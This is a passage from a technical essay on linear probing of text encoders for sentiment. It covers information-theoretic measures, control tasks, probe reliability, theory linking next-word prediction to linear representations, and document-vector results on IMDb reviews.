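If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only logistic regressions, it is the information a linear probe can use, and processing can increase it.

The two measures can differ by a full bit, as they do for the multiplied code h = (s, s·p). This code contains one bit of information about product type, but logistic regression can use none of it. By symmetry, the regression minimizes its average loss by giving every review a probability of one half. Weights that classify three of the four kinds of review correctly raise the loss on the fourth by at least as much as they lower it on the other three combined. If the encoder instead outputs p as a separate unit, the usable information rises from zero to one bit, although the encoder has learned nothing new about the products.

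If a sentiment probe averages 0.4 bits of error per unseen review, and guessing would average one bit, the probe has found about 0.6 bits of linearly usable information. This measure is more sensitive than accuracy because it takes the probe's confidence into account. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also uses a conditional version, which measures how much usable information a representation adds to that in another variable. For sentiment, that variable could be the review's word counts.

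### Measuring how easy the information is to use

Final accuracy is a crude measure of how easily a probe can extract sentiment, because two encoders can reach the same accuracy with very different numbers of labels. Plotting accuracy against the number of labels shows this difference. On the Treebank sentences, Radford and colleagues' probe matched some earlier fully trained systems after about a dozen labelled examples and passed all of them after a few hundred. A hyperplane can separate a dozen points in 4,096 dimensions however they are labelled, so fitting the training examples was not evidence that the vectors encoded sentiment. The probe did well because sentiment was prominent enough in the vectors for the L1 penalty to isolate it with few labels.

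The curve of accuracy against number of labels can also show a ceiling. On 598,000 Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy levelled off after about ten labels and rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labels grew ten-thousandfold. It ended at 95.22 percent, just below a linear classifier on word and phrase counts. The encoder had made it possible to get close to that accuracy with about ten labels, but someone who saw only the final figures would conclude that it had contributed nothing.

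Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn the whole curve into one number. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors of 1,000 reviews, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without the vectors, she needs one bit per label for two balanced classes, or 1,000 bits. With them, she can use what Voita and Titov call the online code:

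1. Alice sends the first 100 labels at one bit each.
2. Alice and Bob each fit the same probe to those 100 labels. The probe's probabilities let Alice send the next block more cheaply, at −log₂ p(y | h) bits per label.
3. They refit the probe to everything sent so far, and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

Say the later blocks contain 100, 200 and 600 labels. With one encoder, the labels in these blocks take 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 bits each, for a total of 500 bits including 100 for the first block. With another encoder, the probe learns more slowly and the labels take 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 bits each, for a total of 570. The two probes are equally good by the last block, but the first encoder has the shorter description length. Voita and Titov also use a second code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights and uses more bits for weights that need more precision. The two codes gave similar results,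 so needing few labels and needing few bits for the weights seem to reflect the same regularity in the vectors.

One test used ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector depending on its context. For parts of speech, the probe's accuracy was 97.8 percent on the trained model's first layer and 95.7 percent on the same layer of a version whose upper layers had random weights. But the online code was about 50 percent longer for the random version, at 294 kilobits compared with 192.

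Another measure is the gap in accuracy between a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same vectors. If a small neural network predicts sentiment much better than logistic regression, the vectors contain information about sentiment that isn't in linear form. On the multiplied code, the gap for product type is 25 percentage points. A gap near zero is consistent with linear coding, but it could also mean that both probes missed the same information. A large gap is also ambiguous, because the nonlinear probe may be computing something that the encoder did not.

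### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to find out how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe learning the task itself, rather than from the representation it reads. They started with part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word in a sentence with one of 45 tags, such as "plural noun", and made a control task with the same inputs and tags. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one tag at random, with common tags more likely, and used it wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. No encoder could have learned these random tags from text, so the probe has to memorise the tag for each word. Memorising them improves accuracy on the test set because words from the training sentences recur there.

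Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They fitted probes to the first layer of ELMo, using about 40,000 sentences of news text:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weights restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
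| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one. The large nonlinear probe can memorise nearly arbitrary tags, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, a popular method that restrains neural networks by switching off random units during training, did not consistently help and in one case reduced selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

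ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second, 97.2 against 96.6 percent, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the word itself easier to identify, and that the probe uses the word's identity as a shortcut to its part-of-speech tag.

Even the linear probe got 71 percent of the random tags right. But it had about 46,000 weights, because it chose among 45 tags and used a separate set of weights for each. Memorisation is a much smaller worry for a sentiment probe like Holmer and Marfurt's, which has 101 adjustable numbers.

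Their control also doesn't transfer directly to reviews. If each review got its own random label, any probe would score 50 percent on unseen reviews, and selectivity would just be accuracy minus 50 points. A useful control needs some structure the probe could exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), that structure is a state's position in a model's chain of reasoning, which a probe could exploit because earlier states succeed more often. One control gives every state at a given position the same random label, so a probe can solve it only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels within each position.

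For reviews, the obvious structure is vocabulary. One could draw two random lists of words, matched in frequency to common words of praise and complaint, and label each review by which list more of its words come from. If a probe predicted these labels as well as it predicted sentiment, that would show that the vectors preserve word counts in general and don't represent sentiment any better than other differences in vocabulary.

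### The dispute over selectivity

Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction that control tasks are meant to test, between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that has merely learned the task. A probe's average error gives a lower bound on the mutual information between vectors and labels, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so they argue that one should always use the best probe available, however complex.

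They also object to the random tags. In real language, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The ideal solution to the control task is therefore a look-up table that returns whatever tag a word had in training. Choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that memorise badly, although knowing a language involves much memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related problem. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48 percent accuracy on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy is due to the probe alone. Vectors that make a word easy to identify will help with any task defined on words, random or not.

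Pimentel and colleagues instead compare the information in a word's contextual vector with that in a vector for the word alone. They found that multilingual BERT's vectors held more information about parts of speech than ordinary word vectors did in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, the gain was at most 12 percent. In some languages the estimated gain was negative, which is impossible for true mutual information, so even their best probes were imperfect.

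Pimentel and colleagues raise the main objection, and the reply to it comes largely from their own theorem. If an encoder gives every text its own vector, a perfect probe finds exactly the information that was in the text, so its result is the same for every such encoder. They accept this and conclude that we can use perfect probes to study language but not representations. They acknowledge that one can read Hewitt and Liang as asking how easy the information is to extract, and they urge others to define ease of extraction properly. Usable information and description length are two attempts at a definition.

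Description length also separates the real tags from the random ones more reliably than accuracy does. On ELMo's lowest layer, which gives each word the same vector in every context, Voita and Titov's probe was 96.3 percent accurate on the random tags and 93.7 percent on the real ones, so its selectivity was negative. But the online code took 302 kilobits for the random tags and only 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

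I think there is a strong case for testing the disentanglement hypothesis with a linear probe, because the hypothesis is about what a linear classifier can do. A larger probe would test a different claim. Memorisation still matters, but a control that treats all use of individual words as cheating would be too strict, because part of judging sentiment is knowing that "terrible" is a negative word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property. It is safer to treat selectivity as a comparison between two tasks for a given probe and encoder.

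### Reliability in recent work

Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly moved from simple sentiment tests to probes that monitor large language models, but the difficulties reported in this research apply to both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper reports that a simple probe could similarly predict sentiment, with better than trivial accuracy, from the vectors that a BERT with entirely random weights produced for 300 IMDb sentences. It recommends comparing every finding with the same analysis of a randomised network, and reports that this comparison removes some false discoveries from probing and makes the remaining effects much smaller.

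A probe may also rely on something that is only correlated with the property. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that probes for concepts in images can classify accurately while relying entirely on spurious correlations. Probes on later layers tend to be more accurate but may match the intended concept less well. In film reviews, a sentiment probe could rely on genre, as it did with the genre-only encoder. Ordinary test data can't reveal this problem because it contains the same correlations.

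A probe's accuracy can also fall when the kind of text changes. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examines probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Probes trained on one dataset often did badly on another, especially when the answers were long, yet a new linear probe trained on each dataset could do well there. The information was still linearly decodable, but its relation to the vectors had changed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports similar trouble with long inputs and multi-turn conversations. High scores on two collections of text are therefore weak evidence of disentanglement if each has its own probe, because the sentiment direction may differ between them. If an encoder had separated sentiment from product type the way the plain code does, the same weights would work for both.

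The experimenter's choices can affect a probe's scores more than differences between models do. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers find such a direction by subtracting the model's average vector for ordinary prompts from its average vector for prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and tried all 36 combinations on four models of different sizes. Depending on the combination, the correlation between score and model size ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. The choice of model explained only 0.8 percent of the variance in the scores. When Noël also varied unreported details, such as which layers to include and whether to drop blank tokens before averaging, these explained 27.5 percent.

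These were differences of averages, not fitted classifiers, and being tested is a vaguer property than a star rating, so a sentiment probe is probably steadier. But it involves similar choices about which layer to use, how to combine the vectors of many words into one, and which ratings count as positive. Noël also found that a direction with no information about testing reproduced much of each published score, because the two sets of prompts differed in surface form. Positive and negative reviews differ in surface form too. For a comparable problem, *Excess Separability* (2026) requires both a task with randomised labels and the strongest classifier one can build from the surface differences.

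### Controls for a sentiment probe

The following comparisons are needed before a sentiment probe's accuracy can count as evidence about the encoder. They don't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects; testing that requires a different kind of experiment.

- **Word counts.** Fit the same classifier to counts of words and short phrases, with the same labels and the same search for λ. Then fit it to the counts and the vectors together, to see whether the vectors make anything usable that the counts do not.
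- **An untrained encoder.** Keep the architecture, randomise the weights and repeat the whole procedure. Only the improvement over this score can be due to training.
- **Control labels with structure.** Use labels that depend on random word lists, as described above. Shuffled labels are worth running as well, but mainly to catch mistakes: accuracy clearly above 50 percent on unseen reviews would mean that test labels had leaked into the fitting.
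- **Fewer labels.** Report accuracy or description length for increasing numbers of labels, averaged over several random draws.
- **A nonlinear probe.** Fit a small neural network to the same vectors, and give it the same control labels, so that a gap in its favour isn't just a greater capacity to memorise.
- **Other kinds of text.** Train the probe on reviews of one genre or product and test it on another, without refitting, and balance positive and negative reviews within each.
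- **Repeated choices.** Vary the random seed, the layer and the way of combining word vectors, and report the spread of scores along with the best one.

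## Why training on text alone could make sentiment linear

The argument's first premise is that a good encoder disentangles the factors of variation. This can be tested if "good" means good at predicting words. It isn't obvious why an encoder that predicts words well should also place positive and negative reviews on opposite sides of a hyperplane, but part of the reason follows from the softmax formula alone.

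### The odds between two words

Let h(x) be the vector that a language model computes for a text x just before it predicts the next word, and let u_w and b_w be the vector and constant that belong to the word w. To get the probability of w, the softmax divides exp(u_w · h(x) + b_w) by Z(x), the sum of these terms over the vocabulary. Take the logarithm for "great", subtract the logarithm for "terrible", and Z(x) cancels:

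log p(great | x) − log p(terrible | x) = (u_great − u_terrible) · h(x) + b_great − b_terrible.

The right-hand side has the same form as a linear probe's score, but its weights come from the model's output layer and were learned without sentiment labels.

Suppose u_great is (1.5, 0.5), u_terrible is (−0.5, 1) and both constants are zero, so the weights are (2, −0.5). An enthusiastic review that breaks off at "All in all, the film was" might have the vector (1, 0.4), which scores 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. Since exp(1.8) is about 6, the model gives "great" about six times the probability of "terrible". A hostile review with the vector (−0.8, 0.4) scores −1.8, so "terrible" is about six times as likely as "great". Anything that shifts the odds between these two words, such as the acting or the reviewer's mood, must change the score by changing h(x). The same is true of "wonderful" and "awful". A weighted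 sum of such scores is still linear in h(x), so a probe can combine many pairs of words.

This identity holds for every model with a softmax output, including one with random weights, whose word odds have nothing to do with sentiment. It is useful only if the model predicts well, and even then it concerns word odds, not labels. If a review breaks off at "The popcorn was", the odds of the next word depend on the popcorn, which may not match the review's label. The identity also applies only to the final layer, because the model transforms the vectors of earlier layers nonlinearly before computing any odds.

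### From word odds to labels

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, treat classification as sentence completion. Someone who knew the true next-word probabilities could classify a review by checking whether ":)" or ":(" was more likely to follow it. Ordinary sentence openings like "The" would take most of the probability, so it helps to append "This movie is" to the review and compare adjectives. Either way, the classifier is a weighted sum of next-word probabilities, with positive weights for words like "good", negative weights for words like "boring" and zero for most of the vocabulary.

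Suppose such a sum achieves a classification loss of τ on the true probabilities, with no weight larger than B in size. Suppose also that a language model's average prediction loss exceeds the lowest possible value by ε. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a linear classifier on the model's predicted probabilities then has a loss of at most

τ + √(2B²ε/γ).

γ measures how well the model's training text covers the reviews in the task. If reviews of that kind make up a thousandth of the text, γ is 0.001. The proof uses a standard inequality to show that when ε is small, the predicted probabilities are close to the true ones on average. In the worst case, all of the remaining error falls on the reviews, so their average error is 1/γ times the average over all the text. Because the weights are bounded, a small error in the probabilities leads to only a small error in the scores.

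The first premise needs this kind of statement, which ties linear classification to a separate measure of how good the model is. But the numerical guarantee is very weak. If opinion words have a total probability of about a tenth, B must be about 10 for scores to reach 1. With γ at 0.001, the second term then falls to 0.1 only when ε is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, a much smaller error than anyone should expect from a trained model. Saunshi and colleagues regard the worst case as pessimistic and give a refined γ that is larger if the model's errors are spread evenly over different kinds of text.

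The bound is also about probabilities, while people usually probe h(x). Probabilities are exponentials of linear functions of h(x), so a weighted sum of them is generally not linear in h(x). Saunshi and colleagues therefore average the word vectors, weighting each by its predicted probability. They prove a similar bound for this average and show that the average is linear in h(x) if log Z is quadratic in h(x), which is roughly true if the word vectors follow a bell-shaped distribution. In GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the linear relation held only loosely. The best linear fit left 18 percent of the average's squared length unexplained on IMDB reviews and 28 percent on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

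They also fitted linear classifiers to several outputs of a small GPT-2 on the Treebank sentences:

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | With a prompt added |
|---|---|---|
| Final vector h(x) | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| Averaged word vectors | 83.3% | 87.3% |
| Probabilities of at most 30 chosen words | 82.6% | 85.4% |
| Probabilities of one or two words per class | 78.7% | 79.1% |
| Random combinations of all the probabilities | 67.5% | 76.4% |

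The probabilities of 30 words are enough to achieve most of the accuracy, which supports the completion account. But h(x) does better than the averaged word vectors that the theorem covers, and Saunshi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't explain why.

### Halves of a document

Other parts of a text can take the place of the next word. Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive estimation reveals topic posterior information to linear models*, use the second half of a document. Their method is a form of contrastive learning, in which a model learns to tell genuine pairs from mismatched ones. Half of the training pairs are the two halves of one document, and the rest join halves of different documents. For the best possible model, the odds that a pair (x, x′) is genuine are

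g(x, x′) = P(x, x′) / (P(x) P(x′)).

The representation of x is the list of these odds for a fixed set of second halves, called landmarks.

Assume that each document has a single topic and that its halves are independent once the topic is known. Then

g(x, x′) = Σ_k P(topic k | x) · P(x′ | topic k) / P(x′).

For a given landmark x′, only P(topic k | x) varies, so each number in the representation is a linear function of the topic probabilities. If the landmarks are numerous and varied enough, a linear function can also recover the probabilities from the representation.

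For reviews, the two topics could be liking and disliking the film. Suppose they are equally common, and the first half of a review makes liking 90 percent probable. A landmark that is four times as probable in a favourable review as in an unfavourable one has the constants 1.6 and 0.4, so g is 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 1.48. For a landmark with the opposite leaning, g is 0.52. The difference between these two values of g, 0.96, is 1.2 times the difference between the two topic probabilities, so its sign gives the more probable sentiment.

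Tosh and colleagues prove that when documents mix several topics, a linear function of the representation can give the expected value of any polynomial in the topic proportions, up to a degree that depends on the number of landmarks. This requires every topic to have an anchor word, a word that never occurs in any other topic. A further theorem bounds the linear function's error by the model's error on the pairing task plus a term that shrinks as landmarks are added, so here too, doing better on the unlabelled task improves the guarantee for the linear classifier.

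They tested a closely related representation on news articles in four categories, learning it from 116,000 unlabeled articles. It did much better than word counts when there were few labels, though word counts became competitive when labels were plentiful. The classifier's accuracy rose steadily as the loss on the pairing task fell.

Film reviews fit the assumptions less well than this suggests. "Terrible" can't be an anchor word for dislike, because people also write favourable reviews of films about terrible events. The two halves of a review also share more than a verdict, including the film, the genre and the writer's habits. The halves are independent given the "topic" only if the topic includes all of these, and the number of landmarks needed grows with the number of combinations.

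### What unlabelled data cannot settle

The theorems so far concern a label that part of the text helps reveal, but the original hope was to recover all the factors at once, each in its own unit. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can guarantee this without assumptions about both the model and the data.

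Their theorem starts from two or more independent factors z with a continuous distribution. It states that there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of f(z) changes with every coordinate of z. The simplest case is a pair of factors s and p that each follow the standard bell curve. The rotated pair

a = (s + p)/√2, b = (s − p)/√2

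also consists of two independent bell curves. For factors that are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one can stretch each into a bell curve, rotate the pair, and squeeze the results back into the interval.

Suppose that a process g turns s and p into a text. A second process could start from a and b, undo the rotation and then apply g. An encoder with one unit for s and another for p is disentangled if the first process is the real one, and entangled if the second is. The two processes produce the same texts with the same probabilities, so even an infinite amount of data couldn't show which is real, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes. The same argument applies to the earlier example with s and s·p.

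Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The researchers found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. They leave open the possibility of learning disentangled representations without labels, since real data may have structure that a suitable model could exploit.

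The theorem rules out a guarantee that a single unit will encode sentiment, but a linear probe can still work. An encoder that outputs a and b has the same form as the rotated code, so a probe can recover sentiment from it. But f could instead rotate each point (s, p) by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin. This also preserves the joint distribution, but it can wind the positive and negative reviews around each other in spirals that no line separates. Training without labels can therefore make sentiment linearly decodable, but showing that it does requires a separate argument.

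The argument relies on context. Suppose the next word y depends on s but not on p. Then y is a side signal, a second observation that carries information about one factor. An encoder trained to predict y needs s, which equals (a + b)/√2, whether we treat s and p or a and b as the real factors. A softmax output then favours representing s so that linear scores can give the right odds. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because it assumes that y depends on s alone, which is an assumption about the data.

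### Determined up to a linear map

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, show how much a side signal can settle. Take two models that have M units each and predict exactly the same probabilities. For any pair of words, their log-odds are equal, so

(u′_great − u′_terrible) · h′(x) = (u_great − u_terrible) · h(x),

leaving out the constants. Collect M such equations, using word pairs whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models. Stacking the difference vectors as the columns of matrices L′ and L gives L′ᵀh′(x) = Lᵀh(x). Both matrices are invertible, so h′(x) = A h(x) for a single invertible matrix A that is the same for all texts.

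Roeder and colleagues call the requirement of M independent pairs the diversity condition. Meeting it requires at least M + 1 words, which is easy with a vocabulary of tens of thousands. A model trained only to predict a two-way label has just one pair, so it can't meet the condition if it has more than one unit.

If a probe classifies reviews perfectly from h(x), another probe can do so from h′(x), because its weights can undo A. So if sentiment is linearly separable in the final layer of one model of this kind, it is also linearly separable in every other such model that makes the same predictions. But some of these models may have a sentiment unit while others don't, because A may mix the units in any way that keeps the information. The plain code and the rotated code are related in this way. Good word prediction is therefore no reason by itself to expect a sentiment unit.

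Real models never make identical predictions. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the models' final layers were much closer to linear transformations of one another than their earlier layers were. The theorem also has a limit that better training wouldn't remove. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out that the theorem relates learned representations to each other, not to the factors behind the data.

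### Theorems about the factors themselves

Any claim about those factors depends on an assumption about how they produce text. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) models them as binary concepts and gives positive versus negative sentiment as one example. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open, and every combination of concept values has its own next word. The paper calls a concept linear if changing it alone moves the vector in the same direction, whatever the other concepts are. If gender is linear, for example, "king" minus "queen" would be parallel to "man" minus "woman".

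They prove this in two ways. The first proof assumes that the model's log-odds for a concept are the same in every context that does not determine the concept, as they would be if all concepts were independent. The difference vectors for that concept are then parallel, except for components that have no effect in those contexts.

The second concerns training. In a context that fixes a concept, words with the wrong value of that concept have zero probability. A softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps widening the gap between right and wrong words. Jiang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of this problem, gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps, eventually points all of a concept's difference vectors in the same direction. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between the vectors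 was at least 0.97, where 1 means parallel. In the language model LLaMA-2, vectors for matching concepts also lined up better than vectors for unrelated ones, but much less closely than in the simulations.

For reviews, the weak point is the assumption that the next word reveals every concept. "The" tells us nothing about whether the reviewer liked the film. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume only that the context and the next word together almost determine the concepts. Their result is

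h(x) ≈ A · [log p(c₁ | x), log p(c₂ | x), …] + b,

where each c is one complete combination of concept values. The final vector is thus approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities that an ideal reader would assign to the combinations. It follows that two texts that differ in a single concept are linearly separable, provided the texts nearly determine their concepts.

This is more general, but it is still not a theorem about sentiment probes. Positive and negative reviews on a real website differ in many ways besides sentiment. The theorem also requires a set of words large enough to satisfy the diversity condition, and learning which of these words occurred must barely change the probabilities of the concepts. "Great" and "terrible" could hardly both be in that set. Liu and colleagues tested their account on 27 binary concepts in several families of language models, and found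 that each concept's probe weights aligned much more with its own difference vector than with those of other concepts.

Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proves without assuming hidden concepts that if a model predicts accurately, the distance between two words' vectors reflects how much the words' contexts differ, with a larger margin of error for rare words. This suggests that context length matters for sentiment. If a model sees only the previous few words, "great" and "terrible" fit many of the same contexts, so their vectors can stay close and the odds between them will vary little. If it sees the whole review up to that point, the two words occur in clearly different contexts, and accurate prediction requires their vectors to be further apart. Wang also splits the excess error of a linear probe into a part inherited from pretraining and a part due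 to the limited number of labels. The inherited part is small only if the evidence for each class is close to linear in the representation, so his conditions partly assume the linearity we want to explain.

### Middle layers and unique contexts

All of these guarantees for language models concern the vector that enters the softmax. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that experiments, including those on sentiment, usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. One possible reason is that the final vector only has to provide the odds of the next word, while earlier layers also hold information the model needs for later words. Lee and colleagues treat the question as open and warn against citing theorems about the last layer to justify probing the others.

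A second difficulty is the assumption that the model has learned the true probabilities. Most long contexts occur only once in the training text, followed by a single word, so a model that fitted this text perfectly would give that word a probability of 1. The theory of neural collapse predicts that its final vectors would then be grouped only by next word and would reflect no other similarity between contexts. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) describes transformers trained on small artificial languages with known hidden factors. Their vectors were organised by the shared factors early in training, but later only by next word. "Good" in the first premise should therefore mean predicting unseen text well, since a perfect fit to the training text could destroy the structure that a probe relies on.

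### A prediction about the corpus

In the equations of Roeder and colleagues, L is invertible, so the log-odds of M word pairs completely determine the final vector, h(x). Two texts with the same next-word probabilities therefore have the same final vector, and a probe on that vector can't detect a factor that doesn't affect those probabilities.

Suppose instead that changing a review from negative to positive raises the log-odds of word pair j by a fixed amount a_j, whatever else the review contains. Writing a for the list of these amounts, the change in the vector satisfies LᵀΔh = a. Hence

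Δh = (Lᵀ)⁻¹a,

which is the same for every review, so sentiment has one fixed direction. If the change depends on the product, this no longer holds. If all words behaved like "unpredictable", which is praise for some products and criticism of others, Δh would point in opposite directions for films and cars, and the vectors would resemble the multiplied code, with its unit s·p, more than the plain one.

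If this explanation is right, experiments should find that a factor is more linear the more it helps predict words in the training corpus and the more consistently it does so across contexts. How much sentiment helps depends heavily on the corpus. Suppose one word in fifty in a review is a choice between praise and complaint, and knowing the sentiment changes the odds from 50:50 to 80:20. The average loss on each such word then falls from 1 bit to 0.72, a reduction of about 0.006 bits per word of review. If reviews make up a thousandth of the corpus and sentiment is useless elsewhere, the reduction is only about six millionths of a bit per word overall. An encoder trained entirely on reviews gains a thousand times as much per word from tracking sentiment.

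A 2025 study by Jack Merullo and others, described by Lee and colleagues, gives this some support. In the two language models it examined, relations between names that often occur together in the training text, such as country and capital, tended to be linear, while rarer ones, such as company and chief executive, did not. Earlier work had found that models could learn both kinds of relation well, so the difference was in how the models represented the information. The finding is a correlation, though, and it concerns relations between names, not classes of texts. The uneven results of Radford and colleagues' byte-level model across tasks, and the sentiment directions that researchers have found in large language models, are closer to the case of reviews.

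The prediction is weaker than the first premise. Genre and product type also shift word odds, so they should be linearly decodable, but the derivation doesn't show that each factor has its own units or that the factors have separate directions. Jiang and colleagues prove that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions, but only by assuming that each concept has the same direction in the vectors for contexts as in the vectors for words.

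Reviews are also an unusually favourable case, because reviewers often state their verdict in the text. When a review ends with "8/10", a model that predicts the "8" from the preceding paragraphs is doing nearly the same task as a sentiment classifier. Phrases like "I loved it" and "a waste of money" have much the same effect, so the text contains something close to labels even though training uses no separate ones. To measure how much this matters, one could delete explicit verdicts from the training reviews, retrain the encoder, and compare the probe's accuracy on the same test set.

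## Document vectors on film reviews and the word-count baseline

Holmer and Marfurt trained four encoders on film reviews alone, which makes a linear representation of sentiment more likely, and fitted linear probes to the encoders' vectors. They did not run the same classifier on the reviews' word counts, but other researchers have, using the same 25,000 test reviews. Those scores are the most direct check on the argument's fifth premise, that a probe would score low if the encoder had not disentangled sentiment.

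### Four ways to make a document vector

The four models are doc2vec, DocNADE, NVDM and SAVAE, which is Holmer and Marfurt's own model. Each learns by predicting the words of a review, and they differ mainly in how they compute the review's vector.

Le and Mikolov (2014), in *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents*, introduced doc2vec under the name Paragraph Vector. It treats the vector v_d of each document as 100 free numbers, which start out random and change during training. In the version that Holmer and Marfurt used, this vector alone has to predict words drawn at random from the document. To save time, they replaced the full softmax with negative sampling, which contrasts each word w in the review with ten words w′ drawn from the vocabulary. Training reduces

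−log σ(v_d · v_w) − Σ log σ(−v_d · v_w′),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). If the review contains "gripping" and the product of the two vectors is 2, the first term is only 0.13. If the product is −2, the term is 2.13, and training moves the vectors closer together.

Doc2vec has no network that maps a text to a vector, so each new review's vector has to be trained separately, with the word vectors held fixed. *Efficient Vector Representation for Documents through Corruption* (2017) reports that this took 4 minutes and 17 seconds for the 25,000 test reviews, compared with 7 seconds for methods that compute the vector directly.

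DocNADE does compute it directly. It predicts each word from the words before it, which it summarises as

z = σ(c + Σ z_w),

where z_w is a vector belonging to word w, c is a constant vector, and σ applies to each coordinate separately. Applying the formula to all the words of a review gives the review's vector.

The Neural Variational Document Model (NVDM) is an autoencoder with noise. Its encoder adds up word vectors and passes the sum through a network with two 500-unit layers, which outputs a mean μ and a spread for each of the 100 coordinates. The decoder takes a random draw z from normal distributions with those means and spreads, and predicts the review's words with a softmax. Training maximises the log-probability of the words minus a penalty that grows as the distributions move away from the standard normal. The probe takes μ as its input.

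SAVAE has the same encoder as NVDM, but its decoder also receives a vector h that summarises the previous five words. The score of the next word is

x_w · (z, h) + b_w,

where (z, h) is the two vectors joined end to end. After "a complete waste of", the preceding words already make "time" likely, so z doesn't have to account for it. Holmer and Marfurt hoped that this would leave z free for what the document as a whole is about.

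The doc2vec loss depends only on products of document vectors and word vectors. Rotating all the vectors together leaves these products unchanged, so the loss is the same whether sentiment has its own unit or is spread over all 100 units. A linear probe is also equally accurate in both cases, so a high score for doc2vec can't be evidence of unit-level disentanglement.

DocNADE, NVDM and SAVAE all start by adding up word vectors, so two reviews with the same word counts get the same representation, even if the order of the words changes the meaning, as in "The film is good, not bad" and "The film is bad, not good". Word order hardly matters in doc2vec either, because the loss for a given document is a sum over its words. By the data-processing inequality, the document vectors can't contain more information about sentiment than the word counts do.

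### The results of 2018

Holmer and Marfurt kept the 10,000 most common words, even very frequent ones such as "the" and "not". They learned the vectors from all 100,000 reviews, including the test texts.

| Model | Accuracy on the test reviews |
|---|---|
| DocNADE | 80.79% |
| NVDM | 88.96% |
| SAVAE | 89.05% |
| doc2vec | 89.89% |

Holmer and Marfurt compared their result with two published ones. TopicRNN, a recurrent language model that takes topic information from the same encoder as NVDM, reached 93.72 percent. The best system they knew of reached 94.09 percent. It combined recurrent networks with virtual adversarial training, which trains on labelled and unlabelled text together, and used much larger hidden representations. They found it remarkable that their vectors came so close even though the encoder had not been fitted to the task.

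The standard error is about 0.2 percentage points for each score and about 0.3 for the difference between two scores, assuming the scores are independent. SAVAE's lead over NVDM is 0.09 points, or some 22 reviews, which is well within that error. The lead of doc2vec over SAVAE is 0.84 points, or 210 reviews. That is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to which reviews were in the test set. It could still be due to chance in training, because the standard error doesn't cover differences between runs of the same model, and Holmer and Marfurt give one score per model.

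DocNADE is more than eight points behind the others, a gap too large for sampling error to explain. But Holmer and Marfurt report that its training was "rather unstable" and that they stopped it when the model predicted words best. The low score may be due to poor training, so it is weak evidence about what DocNADE can represent.

Holmer and Marfurt also measured the quality of the four models in other ways, which allows a small test of the first premise, that good encoders disentangle. On posts from 20 internet discussion groups, they checked whether documents with similar vectors came from the same group. SAVAE did best and DocNADE worst. On the sentiment of film reviews, DocNADE was again last, but doc2vec was ahead of SAVAE. With DocNADE set aside, these results don't clearly support the premise, though three models trained separately on two collections can't settle the matter.

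### The same classifier on word counts

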